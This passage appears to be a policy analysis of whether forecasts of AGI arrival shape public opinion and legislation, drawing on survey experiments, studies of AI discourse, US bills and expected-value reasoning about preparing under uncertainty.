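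The analyst disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction, which may have affected which indicators they chose and how they read them. They considered the comparison with environmentalism inconclusive. They also concluded that the argument over distraction matters less than the one over how large the risks are, because people who agreed about the risks would mostly agree about how much attention each deserved.

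### Experiments that change the date

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University came closest to testing timelines themselves. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts predicting job losses from transformative AI. The texts differed only in the date they gave, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) says they ran the survey in March 2024.

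Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading any of the texts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy preferences. Taken separately, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry, perhaps because people found it more believable than the others.

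This fits Zhang's earlier work. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

What people read about AI can change their political views. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either an invented political statement about AI and automation or no statement. Among those given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about jobs and working conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The experiment did not vary the date of AGI.

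The two experiments differ in more than the date. Battiston and colleagues' statements also promised policies, so readers may have been responding to the promise as much as to the prediction. Their sample was almost five times larger. Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each group, so they would usually have missed a shift of three or four percentage points in a yes-or-no answer. Their result rules out large effects of dates but not small ones.

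If dates have little effect on the public, critics cannot easily claim that a forecast of AGI by 2030 draws voters' attention away from present harms. Hassabis, who has acknowledged that some of his urgency is meant to make people take AI seriously, would also have little reason to think that an earlier date would do so. Ministers and their advisers may respond differently, because dates reach them through briefings and budget plans.

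As of December 2026, no experiment appears to have varied the stated probability of AGI, or told some participants that nobody knows whether AGI can be built, and then measured what policies they wanted. Such an experiment could use questions from a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). The survey asked whether AI would lead to machines able to do every type of job as well as people, and asked only those who expected this how soon it would happen. Researchers could ask half of a sample both questions and the other half only "how soon?", then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between present harms and preparing for AGI. If critics are right that asking when AGI will arrive distracts people from whether it will, the group asked only "how soon?" should set aside more money for AGI.

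## Speeches, reports and bills: does talk of timelines change policy?

Hoes and Gilardi could randomly assign people to read about extinction, but researchers cannot run that kind of experiment on parliaments. Evidence about governments has to come from what executives and officials have said and written, and from what governments did afterwards. Critics of AGI talk have mostly studied what was said and written.

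### What critics find in the texts

Much of this work uses the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and society. The term means a vision of a desirable future that a society shares, its institutions support, and people expect science and technology to bring about. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which promoted nuclear power, drew on such a vision.

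Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the idea to companies by comparing two essays from autumn 2024. One is Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long and confident throughout. The other is *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which is ten times longer and full of qualifications. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

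- The author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, but goes on to foresee the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history, not as the result of decisions by companies and investors. Altman reduces decades of contested research to "deep learning worked".
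- The author admits risks without letting them change the forecast.
- The company seems indispensable to the future, although the author never presents it as a business.

This reading is hard to refute because it treats both a caveat and the lack of one as rhetoric. Barkett anticipates this objection and proposes testing whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow it, as a real one should. Amodei's essay does badly on this test in its discussion of benefits, where he entertains the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress within a decade.

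Vague dates are central to the argument of Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can show in the present that the promise has failed. By presenting AGI as always near but its date as uncertain, companies can demand urgent investment and light regulation without being held to a deadline.

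Belsunces Gonçalves adds that changes in the predicted date often reflect funding cycles and competition. The evidence is a handful of dates from different people, including Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance by 2028 and Amodei's 2024 remark that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. These dates show that people disagree, but showing that funding changes forecasts would require following one person's forecasts through several rounds of fundraising. The paper also wrongly places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May, though it dates the letter 22 March, eight weeks before the testimony. The order matters for working out whether the warnings prompted the hearing or followed from it.

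*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from three opposing sides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy they propose. MIRI proposes a global "off switch", Andreessen proposes free markets, and DAIR proposes community control. Critics who object to talk of inevitability may therefore be making a similar claim themselves. This charge is weaker against DAIR, which insists that people can refuse to build a harmful system.

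Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same determinism in government policy. They point to the EU's AI Act, which assumes that officials can sort systems by risk in advance, and to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations as if more computing always meant more danger. But they say it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries" and leave that question to future interviews. Barkett similarly admits that close reading cannot show whether an essay persuaded anyone.

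The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of AI companies, claims outright that talk of AGI changes policy, by giving governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already live with and a reason to help companies build more. Its 2025 chapter on the mythology of AGI calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". One example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate because he expected AI to have the best chance of solving climate change. The institute points out that earlier promises of a technical fix at least had to explain how the fix would work.

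AI Now also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and it failed to meet its own goals. AI Now offers it as a warning about AGI, but the programme began before anyone used the term, so fear of a rival can start such a programme without talk of AGI.

All of these studies show how people frame AI. To show an effect on policy, a study would also have to establish that a decision came after the claim, depended on it, and differed from what officials would otherwise have done. Officials can decide first and then borrow whatever language is in fashion. Lobbying for a vision of AI also does not guarantee a law that matches it. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an analysis by Bakiner (2023) of 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act, in which the respondents disagreed with lawmakers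 about how the nature of AI should affect the rules.

### From a statement to a decision

Fisher and Severini's account begins with the 2023 extinction statement and António Guterres's response. Massoud (2023), in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, reported that Guterres had warned of a threat on a par with nuclear war and called for a multilateral body to help regulate AI. In the transcript, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), however, Guterres attributed the comparison to scientists and experts, and said that the world must take them seriously. He added that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". The rest of the speech was about hate and lies online, the subject of the policy brief he was launching.

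So in a leading example of extinction talk reaching a world leader, the leader himself warned against distraction. Guterres made the same point that October when he launched an advisory body on AI. In *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he declined to go into "doomsday scenarios" and listed disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and fraud. The extinction statement may have sped up the creation of the advisory body, but the statement gave no date and did not mention AGI, so this case cannot show the effect of a timeline.

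The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and the first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies. DX is the highest priority rating in American defence procurement, and suppliers must fill DX orders first.

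The recommendation names no date. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, defended it in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) by saying that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

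This argument for a race assumes that AGI is possible, and it leaves unclear what would count as winning. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equalled people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, which illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

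The commission can only advise, and the White House did not adopt its goal. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not use the term AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Washington security research institute CNAS, welcomed the omission. President Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the programme's purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

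Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn see more influence from AGI in the Action Plan than the absence of the word suggests. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs, they point out that the plan still emphasises frontier AI, infrastructure and a race for dominance. They want Washington to concentrate on getting existing AI into use, as China does. Given the plan's emphasis, the absence of the word is weak evidence that AGI had no influence on it. But a government that only wanted to sell more American chips and software might have written much the same plan.

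Horowitz and Kahn also collect statements from Congress. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest prediction was one to three years. He and Senator Josh Hawley had published his main proposal, a framework for an independent body to license advanced AI, in September 2023, so the forecast did not start his work on AI rules. It also did not keep him from addressing a present harm, since he and Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children in October 2025.

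Another of their examples, a bill that Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced in July 2025, did lead to a decision. The bill would have made the Pentagon set up a steering committee on AGI, and the defence authorisation act that Congress passed that December ordered a similar one, called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of concern about AGI becoming law. A committee costs little if AGI never arrives, and its members can consider whether anyone can build AGI as well as when.

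According to Horowitz and Kahn, Altman told Trump days before the January 2025 inauguration that AGI would arrive within Trump's term. On 21 January, the two appeared together to announce Stargate, and two days later Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Both plans existed before the conversation, though it may have strengthened Trump's commitment, and the sequence is also what critics would predict if dates drive policy. In March 2024, the press had reported plans for a data centre called Stargate. The order told officials to undo policies adopted under Biden's AI order, which the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal.

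### The bills of late 2026

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed much more than steering committees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). None of the four proposals is law.

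| Proposal | Main measures | What happens if forecasts of AGI are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Little changes, because evaluators test models that exist |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Little changes, unless approval delays useful models for no benefit |
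| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, power to limit how fast capabilities grow | If AGI comes early, it may arrive before the rules do, since most measures take 18 months to start |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced AI development | If superintelligence is impossible, that ban costs nothing, but the pause and the ban on precursors still cost useful products |

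Fear of superintelligence plainly shaped the last of these, so talk of future AI does reach legislation. The predicted date matters less, because the Sanders bill's prohibitions depend on what a system is like and would apply in the same way in 2028 or 2060. A nearer date makes the bill seem more urgent.

The 18 months in the SAFE AI Act are an example of how a forecast date can affect the content of a law. A member of Congress who accepted Kokotajlo's forecast of an Automated Coder in 2028 would want most of the measures to start sooner. One who expected such systems in the 2040s could wait for better evidence before setting limits on growth. An essay in Lawfare argues more generally that even a delay in superintelligence changes which policies make sense.

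### Neglect of present harms

AI Now describes the harm of AGI talk as distraction. Hanna and Bender broaden the idea, calling claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". People who expect a machine to solve every problem have a reason to stop working on those problems. One of Hanna and Bender's examples is Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI computing power. They doubt that directing a large computer would meet anyone's needs. AI Now worries about science budgets, since a government that expects AGI to make discoveries may see no need to pay scientists.

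Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who has sat in on policy discussions, describes how the neglect might happen. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025), participants expect AGI in six to ten years, and anyone who doubts this apologises for being a sceptic. They look for words that believers and doubters can share, such as "safety", and so discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society but not how AI companies might control society. This is one person's experience, but it connects what people say about AGI to the questions they drop, which the studies of texts do not.

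Laws and reports about AI's present harms have not become scarce, as they should have if AGI talk crowded out those harms on a large scale. In December 2024, a month after the commission called for a race to AGI, a bipartisan House task force published a 273-page report on AI (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*). According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the report advises the federal government to be wary of decisions informed by algorithms. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

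The best evidence for distraction is the proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which Hanna and Bender link to promises of AGI. It would have blocked many state laws on present harms. The House passed it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort, wanted states to remain free to protect children and artists, so concern about present harms helped defeat the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He justified it by the race with rival countries, a reason that could apply to any valuable technology and does not depend on AGI.

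These laws cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned AGI. A parliament that passed one law on deepfakes might otherwise have passed three. But critics have yet to name a bill on present harms that its sponsors dropped because of AGI. The nearest example is the moratorium, which failed in Congress.

### A faster race

Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that the main damage is that people who warned AGI was near sped AI up when they wanted to slow it down. He says that by claiming language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the models were vital to the nation's survival. The self-fulfilling race that Fisher and Severini describe, by contrast, could begin with enthusiasts alone.

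Marcus's main example is a dispute between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic. By Marcus's account, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control, and Hegseth turned to OpenAI. Marcus suggests that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason Hegseth pushed so hard. It may have been, but Hegseth wanted to use models that already existed, and he could have wanted them for surveillance and drones without expecting AGI.

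Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* (2025), claims more broadly that American export controls on chips and spending on AI infrastructure rest "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI is near. But the United States imposed the main controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and justified them by the Chinese military's use of advanced chips. Later tightening had other causes too. Schriver told Axios that the abilities of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, came to light at a helpful time because the administration was considering stricter controls.

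Marcus is more persuasive about what policy discussions leave out. His essay responds to a 2025 podcast in which Ezra Klein of the New York Times interviewed Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI. Marcus writes that they discussed what to do about AGI arriving within two or three years and hardly considered that it might take much longer. He lists three possibilities: every remaining problem is solved at once, progress is a slog, or AGI never arrives. He thinks the slog is by far the most likely. When Buchanan called for "intellectual humility", Marcus took this as doubt about the date. Klein replied by email that Buchanan may have meant doubt about what the government should do. If so, the conversation fits claim B closely, because Buchanan was expressing uncertainty about policy rather than about AGI.

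### Who gains

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares talk of AGI to talk of cyberwar, which exaggerates rare catastrophes and hides routine espionage (*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, 2025). He argues that AI companies attract investment by promising AGI, and defence contractors win orders by warning that China or Russia may get there first. This talk draws attention away from ordinary problems, such as commanders trusting automated systems too much, officers losing skills, and money going to AI instead of people.

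Companies have promoted the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". AI Now adds that warnings of extinction can help the same companies, because a technology that could kill everyone sounds powerful and worth keeping from China.

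A company's interest in a forecast is a reason to check it, but does not show that it is wrong, since companies can also profit from true forecasts. Companies may also have an interest in either supporting or opposing regulation. Lindsay says that AI companies advocate safety rules that would burden smaller rivals. Altman did ask the Senate for regulation in 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill, passed by California's legislature in 2024, that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. His objection is close to Mueller's charge of distortion, that fear of AGI produces rules for the wrong problem.

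That month in California, Newsom vetoed the rules for frontier models but signed bills on election deepfakes and digital copies of performers, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. The companies that talk most about AGI had helped to stop the bill that did the most to address dangerous future models. Their conduct fits the company-interest account better than the distraction account, because talk of AGI attracts money whether or not rules follow, while binding rules cost companies money.

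A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state. An incident report records something that has already happened, so legislators can learn from it without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. The Federal Trade Commission is also responding to incidents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which Congress gave it long before anyone forecast AGI.

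## Making policy while the possibility of AGI is disputed

The Federal Trade Commission can subpoena an AI company without taking a view on AGI, but a legislature weighing a licensing system or a national AGI programme has to take one, and the experts disagree. The main reply to the critics is that governments can act despite this disagreement, just as they build barriers against floods that may never come. If the possible loss is large enough, a moderate chance of it justifies some preparation.

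### When doubt about AGI changes the decision

Suppose AGI would cause a loss of 100 units if it arrived by 2035, and a policy would prevent a fifth of that loss. The policy would save 20 units if AGI arrived by then and nothing otherwise, so its expected benefit is 20 units times the probability that AGI arrives by 2035.

Suppose also that forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if it is achievable. Someone certain that it is achievable values the measure at 10 units. Someone who sees a 30% chance that it is not achievable lowers the 50% to 35% and values the measure at 7.

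| Cost of the measure | Pays if the chance of AGI by 2035 is above | Someone with no doubt (50%) | Someone who sees a 30% chance of never (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Adopts it | Adopts it |
| 8 | 40% | Adopts it | Rejects it |
| 12 | 60% | Rejects it | Rejects it |

Doubt about whether AGI is possible affects the decision only for the measure of intermediate cost. To reject the cheapest measure, a sceptic would have to believe there is more than a 90% chance that AGI will never arrive. The most expensive measure isn't worth its cost even to someone certain that AGI is achievable.

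In the example, the measure does nothing unless AGI arrives, but many real measures also reduce harm from existing AI. If this one saved 2 units whether or not AGI arrived, it would be worth adopting at a cost of 1 even if AGI were impossible. At a cost of 8, its threshold would fall from 40% to 30%, and the doubter would adopt it too.

### Preparing before the evidence arrives

Google DeepMind plans its safety work on the assumption that nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "uncertain timelines assumption" and treats a broad range of dates as plausible, including dates before 2030. It defines highly capable AI as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Developers face an "evidence dilemma" because they have to prepare for severe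 harms before they have clear evidence that AI can cause them.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes an "anytime" approach, which relies on safety measures that engineers could quickly add to current systems, such as monitoring a model's actions and restricting who can use its dangerous abilities. It leaves out research that might take many years to produce results.

The assumption concerns when AGI will arrive, not whether it is possible. Shah and colleagues separately assume that present methods will keep producing progress, but they also consider what happens if they are wrong. If progress slows to a crawl, much of their research loses its relevance, but so does most of the danger, and the plan fails "relatively gracefully". If a new method replaces the present ones, they would have to rethink the plan from the start. The slowdown that sceptics expect would therefore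 damage the plan less than AGI built with an unexpected method. But the paper is about how to build AGI safely, so it offers little help to a government deciding whether to let anyone build it.

Helen Toner points out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that many of today's sceptics hold timelines that once counted as short. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and thought preparation premature. If preparation takes a decade or more, someone who expects human-level AI in 15 years has good reason to begin now.

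Toner's range of roughly 3 to 20 years describes prominent forecasters better than it describes experts in general. The spring 2026 expert panel gave a median year of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Still, the panel's median figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which would justify an inexpensive measure. Toner's argument would not persuade someone who expects AGI never to arrive, because that person has no expected date that could move earlier.

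In an online forum debate in late 2025, participants disagreed about how confident a skeptic of near-term AGI can be. One writer put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, arguing that language models would not lead to AGI and that no new method could go from conception to AGI so quickly. An opponent replied that language models themselves had gone from a paper or two in 2018 to Olympiad mathematics in 2025, and compared refusing to prepare with leaving a heater beside the curtains because nobody can guarantee a fire.

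The first writer answered that how soon AGI will come and how early to prepare are separate questions, since someone could expect AGI in 50 years and still want to start preparing now. That is right, but the probability matters too. At 0.1%, the measure in the example is worth 0.02 units, so even the cheapest version is a waste. The writer described the estimate of how long a new method would take as an intuition, which is a reasonable basis for "unlikely" but a weak one for a figure as low as 0.1%.

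In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) considers two other mistakes. One is to plan for a single credible outcome and ignore the others, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but plans as if it will stay quiet because experts find that credible too. The other is to wait for the uncertainty about AI to clear, which probably won't happen until the changes are under way and only crude responses remain.

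Ord does not recommend planning only for early dates. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may neglect such projects. The same criticism fairly applies to relying on the "anytime" approach alone.

### Objections to preparing

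The same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. If the loss in the example were 100 million units, someone who gives AGI a one-in-a-million chance should value the measure at 20 units and adopt even the most expensive version. People reach losses of that size by counting everyone who might ever live. Defenders of preparation can avoid this problem by leaving out such losses and relying on moderate probabilities. Otherwise, opponents can use the same argument against them, because a licensing system also has some tiny chance of ending in permanent tyranny.

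The precautionary principle is a legal rule for acting under uncertainty. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) lists three conditions for using it: scientists are uncertain about a harm, the harm would be serious or irreversible, and inaction is riskier than proportionate prevention. Officials can judge the third condition only by comparing risks, and the dispute over AGI makes that comparison hard.

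The precautionary principle supports very different conclusions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it in international law to the threat AI poses to human existence. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* uses it to argue for safeguards for AI systems themselves, in case they have interests that matter morally. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation creates risks too, so a strict version of the principle would forbid both regulating and doing nothing.

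In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation itself. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A threshold helps a little, because officials who would act on any chance above 5% don't need to know whether it is 20% or 50%. It helps much less when a measure is expensive, because credible estimates then fall on both sides of the threshold.

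Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish "speculative" risks, where nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero but more research could resolve this. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. AGI fits the definition, because it poses no risk if nobody can build it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend paying for better evidence, which is the natural response. But astronomers had their answer years before 2032, and Ord doubts that anyone will have an answer about AI that early.

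The AI Futures Project forecasters dispute the distinction. They point out that people also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. They add that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. They concede that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. This doesn't undermine their argument, which is only that deep uncertainty is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety.

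Preparation can also cost more than it seems to. Sarma and colleagues note that large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than start-ups can, and that nobody can count the inventions that rules discouraged. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. A measure that seems to cost 1 unit may cost 8, and at that cost doubt about AGI would matter to the decision.

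A different cost arises if preparing for AGI brings it closer. Take the doubter's 35% chance, which makes the expected loss 35 units. A national AGI programme that prevented a fifth of the loss would reduce it to 80 units if AGI arrived. But if the programme also raised the chance of arrival above about 44%, the expected loss would exceed 35 units even if the programme were free. (The sum leaves out any good that AGI would do.)

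Forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law as an example. It began as an observation about chips and became the baseline for the industry's shared plans. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

But a government can expect AGI without racing to build it. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed a 2026 proposal by his group for the United States and China to be highly transparent with each other about AI research, so that neither feels forced to race. The race objection is therefore weak against this kind of preparation, though it is strong against some others. The transparency plan's weakness is that it needs two rival governments to agree.

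### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They call this principle robustness. They recommend a strategy of resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever causes it. Against biological weapons, this would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would hinder even an attacker who never used AI. Against hacking, it would include helping schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot afford good defences.

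They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or prohibiting open models, which anyone can download. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable scarce ingredient, and public models trail the leading ones by a few months at most. If a government relied only on restrictions, one discovery that made training cheap could make them ineffective.

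They also object on grounds of liberty. A licensing rule restricts companies and researchers who have harmed nobody, and in their view a state should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This objection has force even when the rule's expected benefits outweigh its harms. But governments already license drugs and aircraft before anyone comes to harm, so the objection cannot rule out every precaution, though it does imply that precautions need a better justification than a disputed forecast.

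The case for resilience also depends partly on views about AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, which help whatever happens. The fourth includes promoting open models and spreading authority among several regulators. They acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course on open models would be difficult, and harder than repealing a licensing law, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

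### What each measure assumes

The table sorts the main proposals by what has to be true for them to be worthwhile.

| Measure | Does its value depend on when AGI comes? | Does its value depend on whether AGI can be built? | If AGI never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No | No | Officials still learn from failures of existing AI |
| Evaluation capacity | Only for how fast to build it | No | Officials can still test models for dangerous abilities |
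| Licensing of powerful models | Partly | Partly | Misuse may slow, but competition suffers |
| Export controls on chips | Yes | Partly | A rival may end up with a stronger chip industry |
| National AGI programme | Yes | Yes | Only by-products remain |
| Pause in advanced AI development | Yes | Mostly | People lose useful products for as long as it lasts |
| Ban on superintelligence alone | Only for its urgency | Yes | It costs little and prevents nothing |

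Both the AI Futures Project forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor support whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which does not require a forecast. Evaluation capacity, meaning the staff and access a government needs to test models, is nearly as independent of the dispute, though a nearer date is a reason to build it sooner. Testers need access to models before release.

The value of licensing depends on how society uses the extra time it provides. Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, also opposes nonproliferation and prefers using "adaptation buffers", the periods between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone else. A licence might lengthen such a period by a few months. That would help somewhat against hackers today, and it could help far more if AI were about to start improving itself without people.

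Export controls are the clearest example of a policy that makes sense if AGI comes in 2028 but could be a mistake if it comes in 2035. Ord notes that by 2035 China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to the American controls, and that the controls may by then have helped it get ahead. He says the White House considered this danger but was concentrating on shorter timelines.

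A national programme rests on the strongest assumptions, that AGI is both feasible and fairly near, and is also the measure most likely to speed up a race. Timing matters for a pause for a different reason. The losses it causes accumulate every year, so a government that begins one ten years too early bears ten extra years of them.

Governments can tie some of these choices to events instead of dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing policy if AI automates more than half of AI research. They would let officials respond to measured unemployment, but warn that better unemployment insurance and retraining take years to set up, so legislators would have to start before the layoffs. Waiting for such events works badly if progress is so fast that the harm arrives at the same time.

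The two camps agree on several measures that would make sense whichever side is right. In the Asterisk essay, they supported transparency from developers, independent audits and government capacity to track AI. Yet in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support. They blame slow and divided government. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.
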